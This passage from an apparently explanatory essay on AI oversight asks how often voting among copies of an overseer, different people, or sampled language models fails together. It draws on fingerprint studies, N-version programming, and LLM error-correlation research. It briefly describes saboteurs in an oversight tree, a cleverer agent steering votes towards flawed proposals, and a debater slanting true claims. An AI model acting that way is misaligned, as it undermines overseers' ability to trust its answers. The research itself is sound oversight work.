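The time available for each answer also matters. Ulery and colleagues suggest that examiners' decisions may be more repeatable at work than in the test, because examiners at work usually have hours or days to reconsider a decision, whereas the test didn't let them go back. A copy with 15 minutes could catch some of its own slips before answering, and the remaining failures would be more likely to recur.

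### Rare failures

These studies all concern ordinary errors, which people make at rates from one in a thousand cases to nearly half. If a quarter of an overseer's rare failures recurred every time the same case came up, as in one reading of the fingerprint data, voting among copies could reduce rare failures by at most a factor of four. But there is no good reason to expect one-in-a-million failures to recur as often as false negatives do.

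The double-pass model shows how unreliable it can be to extrapolate from common errors to rare ones. With a γ of 0.6, unlimited voting removes only about a quarter of the errors of someone who fails 16 per cent of the time. If the same bell curves held for someone who fails once in a million trials, voting would reduce their failures by a factor of about 67, because such a rare error requires both an unusual stimulus and unusual noise. But a rare failure could just as easily come from a persuasive argument that fools the overseer every time, and voting would not prevent that. Data on common errors can't show which kind of rare failure is more frequent.

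The false positives in the fingerprint study are the closest thing to rare failures in this evidence, but there were only four retests. A sample as large as the 226 false negatives would put the repeat rate within about six percentage points. At a failure rate of one in a million, collecting that many failures would take about 226 million questions, or more than 900 working years at 30 seconds each. Testers who deliberately looked for failures could collect them much faster, but they would mostly find ones caused by misleading arguments and trick questions. Copies are most likely to repeat those failures, so the sample would overstate the repeat rate.

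## Different people in place of copies

Every copy of an overseer repeats that person's fixed failures, but somebody else might answer the same questions well. Suppose the designers of a tree have a pool of suitable people, and let θ(x) now be the share of them who fail on question x. A person picked at random from the pool fails on x with probability θ(x), just as a randomly chosen run did, so the formulas for voting stay the same. But if one overseer always gets a question wrong, θ is 1 among that overseer's copies, while it might be close to 0 in the pool.

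A large vote among different people removes failures peculiar to a few of them and keeps the ones that most of them share.

### Inputs that harm only a few people

Flashing lights reliably harm some people but leave most unaffected. Jordan and Vanderheiden (2024), in *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy*, give the usual estimate that one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy, in which flashes, bold patterns or certain colour changes can trigger seizures. According to *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof‐of‐principle trials*, flashing light produces abnormal brain activity in these patients "repeatedly and reproducibly".

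In 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* alternated large red and blue fields at 12 hertz, and 685 children in Japan went to hospital. Suppose a copy in a tree opens a similar clip during its research. If the designers picked the overseer at random, the overseer has a one in 4,000 chance of having photosensitive epilepsy, in which case the clip could incapacitate every copy who sees it. A vote among three different people would be at risk only if at least two of them had the condition, and the chance of that is about one in five million.

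Doctors can test for photosensitivity by flashing lights at a patient while recording brain activity. But few people take the test, so many of those at risk don't know it. An overseer could have other weaknesses that nobody has thought to test for.

Using different people also makes an attacker's job harder. In 2008, malicious users posted flashing animations on forums hosted by the Epilepsy Foundation, where they could expect to find vulnerable readers. An attacker who knows the overseer's identity can similarly look for that person's weakness. Against a panel of different people, the attacker needs something that works on most of them. It is unclear whether any text affects a few readers as dependably as flashing lights do, though an argument that plays on one person's private fears might come close.

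### Errors that most people make

Some questions mislead most people. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and most said yes. The capital is Harrisburg. Many people probably knew only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state. Giving more weight to confident answers didn't help, because people who said yes were about as confident as those who said no.

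Experts make shared errors too. When Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals to price twentieth-century works, most guessed low, since expensive works are rare. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. Voting made the result worse because the average professional was more likely to be wrong than right.

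Prelec and colleagues propose asking people both to answer a question and to predict how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted. Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and people believe that 90 per cent would say yes if it were and 60 per cent would if it weren't. Their average prediction will fall between these figures. If 60 per cent say yes, "no" is more popular than predicted, so the method chooses it. Across 490 questions, this "surprisingly popular" method made 21 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. It nearly halved the errors on state capitals, but cut those on general knowledge by only 14 per cent.

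Choosing the surprisingly popular answer, the one that gets more votes than the voters predicted, could help a tree with questions that have a few fixed answers, provided some voters know better than the rest. It does nothing for exact copies. If they know they are identical, they predict a unanimous vote and get one, so no answer is surprisingly popular. It also can't correct an argument that fools everybody.

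### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers wanted to use several versions of a program as backups for one another, an approach called N-version programming, so they tested how often programs written by different people fail on the same inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes renewed interest in the approach now that language models make extra versions easy to produce.

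In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

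The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. Two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed at once on two of those. Knight and Leveson therefore rejected the assumption of independence.

Their counts also show how well votes of different sizes would have worked, averaged over every possible choice of programs.

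| | Failures per million cases if independent | Failures per million cases in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
| Vote of 3 | 1 | 37 |
| Vote of 5 | 0.002 | 10 |
| Vote of 17 or more | almost 0 | 0 |

A vote of three programs failed far more often than it would have if the programs failed independently, but only about a nineteenth as often as a single program. When one program failed on a case, another picked at random also failed just under 2 per cent of the time, whereas an exact copy would have failed every time. No case had a θ above 0.3, so a vote of 17 programs would never have failed.

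This favors voting among different people, but a million cases can't rule out rare failures that most people share. By the 3/n rule, such failures could still occur in up to three cases in a million.

Averages also hide large differences between programs, one of which produced about half of all the failures. Littlewood and colleagues note that some votes of three programs were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so one carefully chosen overseer could be better than a panel.

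About half of the faults in the code involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Experience didn't prevent shared failures. A participant with over ten years of professional programming experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a student who had none.

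### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had developed them casually and tested them too little, and that better methods would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiments at UCLA had produced different results.

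In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they could find no evidence that the UCLA experiments had tested independence. Their own programs also had lower failure rates than any the UCLA group had published. A group led by NASA had since collected the same kind of data from 20 other programs and reached the same conclusion. Knight and Leveson added that they had never called N-version programming useless, only said that nobody should calculate its reliability by assuming independence.

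One disagreement was about what to count. Avizienis and a colleague pointed out that there was only one identical pair among the 82 faults they had removed from six programs before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. Two overseers can likewise get the same question wrong for unrelated reasons. If their wrong answers differ, an agreement check will catch the problem, so counting every joint failure somewhat overstates the danger to a tree that can refuse to answer.

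Knight and Leveson were right that separately written programs don't fail independently, but how strongly their failures correlate varies a lot between tasks. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, suggests that the missile task may be close to a worst case. The task combines many conditions with "or", so a mistake in one condition affects the result only when all the others are false. Inputs that make most conditions false therefore tend to expose errors in several programs at once, even if the underlying mistakes are unrelated.

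Other tasks gave different results. Bishop reports that voting among three programs in the NASA experiment reduced failures by only a factor of four compared with a single program, although figures quoted by Knight and Leveson imply a factor of 30. In a later flight-control experiment, with a better specification and more testing, the factor was about 13. Among more than six thousand programs for one fairly simple problem, θ varied so little between inputs that voting would have helped almost as much as if the programs failed independently.

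### Choosing people who find different things hard

Designers don't have to pick overseers at random from one pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory to programs written with deliberately different methods. For overseers, the equivalent might be different professions. Let θ₁(x) be the share of engineers who fail on question x and θ₂(x) the share of lawyers, with averages p₁ and p₂. If one engineer and one lawyer answer the same random question, then

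P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance is positive if questions that are hard for engineers tend to be hard for lawyers too, and negative if they tend to be easy for lawyers. For two people from the same pool, the covariance is the variance of θ, which can't be negative.

Suppose half of a tree's questions are technical and half are legal. Engineers fail on one technical question in 10,000 and 19 legal questions in 10,000, and lawyers do the reverse, so everyone has an average failure rate of one in a thousand. Two engineers both fail on about 1.8 questions in a million. An engineer and a lawyer both fail on about 0.19 in a million, well below the one in a million expected if their failures were independent.

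However, this advantage disappears if some questions fool everybody. If just one question in 10,000 does, either pair fails together on about 100 questions in a million, and their professions hardly affect the rate.

Negative covariance seems to be unusual. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from the missile experiment and a negative one in data from an experiment in which researchers had planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived. Bishop describes a more natural example from two reactor-protection programs. On a certain function, one program always produced a 1 when it failed and the other always produced a 0, so they were never wrong together. An overseer who is too trusting and one who is too suspicious might complement each other similarly on yes-or-no questions.

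Mixing professions does not always help. If lawyers are much less reliable than engineers overall, an engineer and a lawyer can fail together more often than two engineers. A mixed majority vote can do worse even when everyone is equally reliable. Suppose engineers and lawyers always fail on one question, lawyers and doctors on another, and doctors and engineers on a third. If each question comes up once in a million, a vote by three engineers fails twice in a million, but a vote by one person from each profession fails three times. An agreement check among the mixed group would catch all three failures, because one member answers each question well.

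### People who rely on the same source

Different people can fail together because they have read the same misleading answer, as might happen when several voters in a tree rely on one helper's reply. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation in *Confirmation Bias*, where people judged answers from an AI system.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Participants in the second wave also showed this effect, although they earned a $15 bonus for every correct answer. Half the participants received a list of things to check, also written by GPT-4, but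 it didn't improve their accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues measured participants' confidence in the correct answer on a log-odds scale. The standard deviation was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between people, so the variance between questions was almost nine times as large. This suggests that swapping one participant for another would usually change little. But the figure for people reflects only how well each person did overall, so we can't tell from it how many mistakes were peculiar to one person.

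Ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers averaged 73 per cent accuracy, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups, and two of the ten outscored all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people is a small sample, but seeing the same answers seems to have made people more alike without making them more accurate. That would make voting less useful, because it relies on people making different mistakes.

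Voters in a tree could avoid this if each had a separate set of helpers. But if every vote of three used separate helpers, the work would triple at each level and be 81 times as great after four levels. Showing voters a case for each answer takes less work. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, this improved accuracy on questions that the AI system had got wrong, but not overall. They caution that their results are of limited use for judging more elaborate forms of oversight.

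### One panel throughout, or a new person at each node

A tree can use different people in two ways. Several people can vote on the same question at every node, or a different person can answer alone at each node. Only voting lets a good answer override a bad one. Putting a different person at each node can make it more likely that some node fails.

Littlewood and Miller point out that the theory works equally well with people and questions swapped. Let φ(h) be the share of questions on which person h fails. If one randomly chosen person answers D independently drawn questions, the chance that none of the answers fails is

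E[(1 − φ)ᴰ], which is at least (1 − p)ᴰ,

where p is the average of φ over the pool. The expression on the right is the chance of no failures if a new person answers each question.

Suppose nine people in ten never fail, and the tenth fails on one question in 100,000. The average failure rate is one in a million. In a tree with a million different questions, copies of one randomly chosen person have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure. With a new person at every node, the chance is 63 per cent. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, but with copies the failures all occur in the tenth of trees where the chosen person is one who can fail.

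Repeated questions increase the difference, as they did for slips. If 10,000 nodes open the flashing clip and all are copies of one person, there is a one in 4,000 chance that they are all vulnerable to it. With a different person at each node, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one is vulnerable.

Using different people across the tree prevents one person's failures from affecting every node, which helps if the tree can tolerate a few bad answers. It also lets designers match people to questions. In the earlier example, sending technical questions to engineers and legal ones to lawyers would cut the failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 without any voting.

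A sensible compromise is to choose a small panel of different people and put copies of all its members at every node. The other members can outvote one who fails alone, and answers to a repeated question are still right or wrong together. If the members share a tenth of their failures and the rest are unrelated, a panel of three does as well as a vote of three copies did when a tenth of the failures were fixed across copies.

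### What different people cost

Using different people instead of copies means vetting more people. Suppose that each person who passes careful vetting still has a 1 per cent chance of sabotaging the tree. A tree made of one person's copies then has a 1 per cent chance of consisting entirely of saboteurs. A panel of three has a 3 per cent chance of including at least one saboteur, but only about a 0.03 per cent chance of having a majority of them. If 10,000 different people each answered one question, we would expect about 100 saboteurs.

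In Christiano's scheme for reliability amplification, a malicious agent can't outvote the other two, but if it is much cleverer than they are, it can tip the balance between their proposals towards one with a flaw they can't see. A panel of different people is more exposed to this than a group of copies of one person, because its members can differ in ability.

People also have different values. In the transit example, the answer depends partly on how much the overseer cares about future generations, and honest people could disagree about that. A vote settles the disagreement at one node, but votes at different nodes can combine into a conclusion that most of the panel rejects. Suppose a city should build a tram line only if it is both affordable and useful. One member thinks it is both, another thinks it is only affordable, and the third thinks it is only useful. A majority says yes to each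 subquestion, so the tree's answer is to build the line, though two of the three members oppose it.

Even people who share values may give different good answers. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks one of the hundred at random. If agents with good answers can't recognise other good answers, there may be no way to tell the bad answer from the rest, and the failure rate can't fall below 1 per cent however many agents take part. Exact copies avoid this problem because they all pick the same answer.

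Agreeing on a plan with several steps is harder still. Three overseers might split a question in three sensible ways, each with a different idea of how to combine the replies. If the panel adopts one person's split and that person later fails, the others may not know how to finish the job. Christiano proposes that the agents develop a shared plan that any of them could continue. But discussing plans and criticising proposals takes time that they could have spent on the question.

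Discussion also tends to spread mistakes between people, but keeping people apart can leave mistakes uncorrected. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against using different software versions in its 777 aircraft because this would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which was an important protection against errors in the requirements. Overseers who can't talk to each other might similarly all misread an ambiguous question that a short conversation would have cleared up.

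### A group as the overseer

A commenter on Udell's post argued that the overseer, "H," in a real system would almost certainly be a group of researchers with software and access to outside advice. More generally, H would be whatever human process produced the answers that a model learns to imitate. Udell agreed that research groups with bylaws and tools might resist dangerous ideas better than individuals, though he hadn't examined this closely. The commenter still thought it useful to start with one person, so that people don't dismiss the problems too quickly.

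Using a group puts different people in each node, but exact copies of the group still fail together. The group may fail on fewer questions than a typical member would, because one person who spots a flaw can explain it to the rest. It can also fail on questions that most members would have answered well alone, if a confident colleague talks them out of the right answer.

Testing a group means testing its members together, because separate tests would miss failures that arise in discussion. If ten people spend 15 minutes together on each question, going through the earlier tree's 100,000 distinct questions takes about 120 person-years of work, not counting the time to judge the answers. If a member leaves, the group has a different failure set, and the old results no longer guarantee anything.

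## When the copies are a trained model

Any tree someone builds now will consist of runs of a model trained on the overseer's answers, whether the overseer is one person or a group. Training can remove some of the overseer's failures and add others, and every run shares the systematic ones that remain.

### What training does to the overseer's failures

A model in training learns to predict the overseer's answers. It can't learn to predict slips, because nothing in the question causes them. If the overseer answered a hundred similar questions and slipped on one, the best prediction for all of them is still a good answer. But if the overseer makes the same mistake on every question of a certain kind, the model can learn that mistake, and it will reproduce it if it imitates the overseer well.

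Averaging works less well if the model memorises individual answers. Suppose the overseer answers 100,000 training questions and slips on about 100 of them. A model that memorised one of these slips would repeat it in every run, turning it into a fixed failure.

Rare fixed failures mostly won't appear in the training data. If the overseer always fails on the same one in ten million questions, there is only a 1 per cent chance that 100,000 training questions include any of them. When the model is given such a question, its answer depends on how it generalises from other questions and on what it learned before training on the overseer's answers. It might get the question right, or it might fail on a different one that the overseer would have found easy. The model therefore needs to be tested even if the overseer's failing questions are known.

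A model can sometimes do better than its teacher, even when the teacher's mistakes are systematic. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained larger language models on answers from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models started at 75.1 per cent accuracy, below the smaller models' 79.2 per cent, and reached 82.5 per cent after training. Some of the questions that the small model got wrong were ones the large model could answer after training on correct answers. When trained on the small model's answers instead, the large model avoided the small model's mistake on 72 per cent of these questions.

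The larger models gained most where their mistakes had differed most from their teacher's, so their earlier knowledge was probably correcting some of the bad answers. This is encouraging for factual questions, but less clearly an advantage on a question such as how much to care about future generations, where a model that departs from the overseer's answer has failed to imitate the overseer.

The model's own failures could easily outnumber the ones it inherits from the overseer. To be 95 per cent confident that the model's own failures occur on fewer than one question in ten million, testers would need to try about 30 million random questions without finding such a failure. If the overseer spent 30 seconds on each question, just supplying the answers for comparison would take about 120 working years.

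In iterated amplification, failures can also pass from one round to the next, because a bad reply from the current model can end up in the next model's training data. Richard Möhn, who had funding and advice from Christiano, wanted to know when this process raises the failure rate and when it lowers it. If training alone removed enough failures, a separate reliability amplification step might be unnecessary.

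Möhn took the code from the 2018 experiments, added failures to the overseer's part and trained a tiny model on easy tasks. The model became more reliable than the faulty overseer and model that together produced its training answers. Möhn called this encouraging, but reported that the other results either confirmed how the code worked or were useless because of mistakes in the experiments. Möhn planned to try reinforcement learning next, in which a model learns from rewards instead of example answers, but left the field in 2020. The experiments are a small demonstration that training can remove failures, but the overseer in the 2018 code was a program, so they are not evidence about a person's fixed failures.

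### Randomness in a model's answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Two runs with the same prompt have the same probabilities until they pick different tokens.

Repeated samples are therefore like copies of a person from one snapshot. Each sample is drawn with separate randomness, but all of them come from the same weights (the numbers set in training) and the same prompt. So they have the same θ(x) on every question, and they fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

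A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a question with a one-word answer and only two possible replies, this changes the chance of failure from θ to

θ^(1/T) / [θ^(1/T) + (1 − θ)^(1/T)].

| Chance of failure at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
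| 10% | 1.2% | almost 0 |
| 40% | 31% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Lowering the temperature, like adding voters, helps when θ is below one half and hurts when it is above. At a temperature of zero the model always picks the most likely token, so in principle its runs are identical. A model that had learned the overseer's probabilities perfectly would then give, in a single run, the answer that an unlimited number of the overseer's copies would reach by voting.

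Raising the temperature above 1 moves θ towards one half but never past it, so it can't fix a majority vote, though it could help an agreement check. When θ is 0.99, 20 samples all fail together 82 per cent of the time at T = 1 and 15 per cent at T = 2. But the higher temperature also raises a slip rate of one in a million to one in a thousand, so the check would refuse about 2 per cent of ordinary questions.

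Real answers are many tokens long, and temperature acts on each token separately, so the formula is only a guide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the programs a model wrote varied less than the programs it had trained on, and changing the temperature didn't solve this.

### A million steps without an error

The million-step puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues solved by voting was the Towers of Hanoi. A player moves a pile of disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model, GPT-4.1-mini, the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model had to return the next move and the new position.

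The system kept sampling answers to each step until one was three votes ahead of every other. If there are only two candidate answers, and each vote is wrong with probability θ, a rule that requires a lead of k votes picks the wrong answer with probability

θᵏ / [θᵏ + (1 − θ)ᵏ].

This is the temperature formula with k in place of 1/T. At a θ of one in a thousand, a lead of three votes reduces the chance of failure to about one in a billion per step, or about one in a thousand for the whole puzzle. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead.

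However, the calculation depends on every step having a low θ. If a single step had a θ of 0.6, the vote on that step would probably be wrong, and the chance of a perfect run would fall from 99.9 per cent to about 23 per cent.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tried the model twice on the same 10,000 steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. This is weak evidence that errors rarely repeat, because the sample of errors was small. At an error rate of about one in a thousand, each run would contain about ten errors, and zero repeats out of ten is consistent with a true repeat rate of up to 26 per cent.

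The full run did produce shared errors. When the researchers counted every answer a program could parse, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Many of the bad answers came from responses in which the model's reasoning had become muddled and circular. The error rate was about one in ten for responses longer than about 700 tokens, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. The system therefore discarded any response that was too long or had the wrong format, and sampled again. This hardly changed the average error rate, but it removed many of the shared errors.

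One step still needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers that the paper prints, the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one and moved another disk onto it. But these answers recorded the resulting pile in two different ways, so they counted as separate candidates. The correct answer won, and further samples confirmed that it was the most common, but its lead would have been smaller if the wrong answers had matched.

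Errors in this task were unusually easy to correct because the steps were tiny, each had one exact answer, and the prompt supplied the strategy, so the model never had to decide how to approach the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish this kind of execution from insight, and leave insight mostly to future work. But they tried a small tree in which models also voted on how to split a multiplication into parts. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit problem and about 95 per cent of six-digit ones. Models in a tree that compares transit systems would also have to choose the subquestions, but many of those would have no exact answer for votes to match.

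### Samples from one model and from several

Voting among different models usually helps more than voting among samples from one. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. They discarded the programs that failed three basic tests and simulated votes among the rest.

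They then compared the improvement from voting with the improvement expected if failures were independent. Votes among three programs by the same model gave 27 per cent of the expected improvement, and votes that included more than one model gave 44 per cent. Using five programs instead of three didn't raise either figure. Some of the same-model votes mixed programming languages, which also helped a little, so plain repeats of one request might do even worse.

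Some faults came mostly from a few models. The researchers examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 254 programs were too slow for large inputs, and four models had written 209 of them. On another, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same underlying mistake. Two wrong answers that look different can therefore share a cause, so disagreement is poor evidence that errors are unrelated.

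No mixture beat the best single model. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was right 98 per cent of the time by itself, while the best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, was right 97 per cent of the time.

### Similar mistakes in more accurate models

Models can also give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and about 14,000 questions and the other with 349 models and about 12,000 questions. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

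Random choice is a low baseline, since question writers try to make some wrong options tempting, and people would presumably favour those too. Still, with a match rate of 60 per cent, an agreement check would catch only 40 per cent of the cases in which both models were wrong.

Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

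Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure, which corrects for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because they are both right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two independent models that are each right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions agree 82 per cent of the time by chance. If they actually agree 91 per cent of the time, their similarity is 0.5, because 91 per cent is halfway between chance and complete agreement. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the increase.

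In the programming study, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, apparently because the stronger models avoided simple errors that several weak models made. Both results could be right, since a multiple-choice test offers only a few wrong answers, while a program can go wrong in many more ways. Some of the agreement on multiple-choice tests might also come from mistakes in the answer key, because accurate models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. It is therefore unclear whether better models will make voting more or less useful in a tree.

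Similarity also affects testing. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct answers, and every judge favoured models whose mistakes resembled its own. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. Testers who use a model to search for failures in a closely related model will probably miss some of the most important ones.

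### Programs written by agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile experiment with AI agents in place of students. They ran 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, once each. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random cases.

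More than half of the 48 programs never failed. The average was 387 failures, compared with about 700 for the students' programs, though Shape of Code suggests that the students' inexperience may explain the difference. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

One of the agents' programs failed on 10,469 cases, and chance overlaps with it account for about 85 of the 115 joint failures expected if the programs failed independently. Without that program, about 30 joint failures would be expected, but at least 419 still occurred. Including it makes the agents look less correlated than the students, whose programs failed together ten times as often as predicted.

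Nearly all the joint failures came from one mistake. The programs had to decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. The published averages imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 cases.

Votes of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a factor of three, whereas votes among the students' programs cut failures by a factor of 19. About two thirds of the possible trios never failed, but many of the others still failed on all 419 cases. A larger vote would have corrected this mistake, because θ on those cases was only about 0.38.

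Changing the agent system made little difference. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same cases in 65 per cent of pairs from the same system and 55 per cent of pairs from different systems. Since Ron and colleagues ran each combination only once, their results don't show how often the same agent would repeat a mistake on a second run.

### Research by many copies of one model

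Shared mistakes would be especially serious if models did the research used to decide whether other models are safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a hypothetical AI agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk looks low. But if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how agents behave, they provide little more evidence than one paper, and someone who combines them as if they were independent will be much too confident.

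The paper argues that research by AI agents may be more correlated than human research because the agents share weights, training data and training methods. Agents that learned from the same reward model, for example, would inherit its biases.

Human researchers also share training, methods and fashionable ideas, so their errors can be correlated too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* lists reviewers' common biases and the field's common assumptions as further sources of correlation. The argument therefore depends on whether models share more errors than people do, and most of the measurements above have no human group for comparison. In the missile experiment, which has one, the agents' failures seem to have been at least as correlated as the students'. Kim and colleagues also cite a study of creative tasks in which different models' responses resembled each other much more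 than different people's did. These results give the argument modest support, since neither task is much like safety research.

Correlation is easier to study among models than among people. Nobody can have a scientist redo a year's work a hundred times from the same starting point, but developers can rerun an agent, swap the model and see which conclusions change. This would expose conclusions that depend on chance or on one model's quirks, but not an assumption that every available model shares. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* also warns that groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two appear correlated.

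### Imitations of one overseer

The results about sampling apply directly to a model that imitates one overseer, since they depend only on how the model produces answers. Developers can measure θ much more easily for a model than for a person. A person who answered one question a thousand times, at 30 seconds each, would need more than eight hours and would remember the earlier answers. A model can do all thousand runs in parallel, with no memory of the others. Somebody still has to judge the answers, but this may take little work if most of them are identical.

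The measured correlations between models are less useful here because they come from general-purpose models on exams and programming tasks, where errors are common. Several models trained to imitate the same person would probably fail together more often, because they would all learn from the same answers. Mixing them could still help, but only with failures that the overseer doesn't cause.

For example, suppose that the models inherit fixed failures from the overseer on one question in ten million, and that each model has fixed failures of its own on one in 100,000. A vote among samples from one model would leave a failure rate of about 10⁻⁵. If the models share a tenth of their own failures and the rest are unrelated, a vote among three models would reduce the rate to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. Adding more models could not bring it below 10⁻⁷, because they all learned from the same person.

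## Asking the same question in different forms

A tree can also contain several wordings of the same question. Exact copies are certain to agree only when they read the same words, so three copies given different wordings can disagree. A vote among them can then correct a failure that would otherwise have been unanimous.

Suppose a copy needs to know what a tram line costs to maintain, and there are 20 natural ways to ask. One of them asks for the cost per kilometre in a way that the overseer always misreads as the cost of the whole line. The overseer answers the other 19 well. If all three copies receive the bad wording, they all fail. If a program picks a wording at random for each copy, each fails with probability 0.05, and the vote fails with probability

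3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 per cent.

The share of wordings that fail, w, now replaces θ. Adding voters makes the vote fail less often if w is below one half and more often if it is above. If 12 of the 20 wordings misled the overseer, a vote of three would fail 65 per cent of the time.

Exact copies given the same request to reword a question will all produce the same rewording, so each needs a different instruction, such as to ask for a ten-year total or to translate the question into French. A copy who rewords a persuasive argument has to read it first, and may pass on the persuasion. A program that swaps words mechanically can't be persuaded, but it is more likely to change the meaning.

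Letting an interested party pick the wording is also risky. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater who makes only correct claims can still choose which ones to present, how to frame them and in what order. In the paper's model, a debater can slant each report slightly without hurting its chance of winning, and the information the slant conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

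If the question comes up at many nodes, the tree should vote once and save the result. In the tram example, a single saved vote has a 0.7 per cent chance of a bad result. If 100 nodes each held a separate vote with fresh wordings, the chance of at least one bad result would be 52 per cent.

### Random self-reduction

For some mathematical problems, any question can be replaced with random ones. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994) used this in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* to get reliable answers on every input from a program that is right on most of them.

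The simplest case is a linear function, which satisfies f(u) + f(v) = f(u + v) for every u and v. It follows that

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

One can find f(x) by picking r at random, running the program on x + r and on r, and subtracting the second output from the first. The method requires a set of inputs in which adding a random element to any input gives another random element, as UC Riverside's *SelfTestingCorrecting* states. Both of the program's inputs are then random, even if the program always gets x wrong.

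For example, let f(x) be the last two digits of 7x, for x from 0 to 99, with sums and differences wrapping around at 100. Suppose a program computes f correctly except at 15, where the right answer is 5. Asking it for f(15) a thousand times gives a thousand wrong answers. But f(15) also equals f(15 + r) − f(r) for any r. If r is 40, the program correctly returns 85 for f(55) and 80 for f(40), and the difference is 5. The method fails for only two of the 100 possible values of r, 0 and 15, because only those require the program to evaluate f(15).

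In general, if the program is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, each of its two answers is wrong with probability 1 per cent, so the result is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time. A vote among three results, each with its own r, is wrong at most

3 × 0.02² − 2 × 0.02³ ≈ 0.12 per cent

of the time. This holds for every x.

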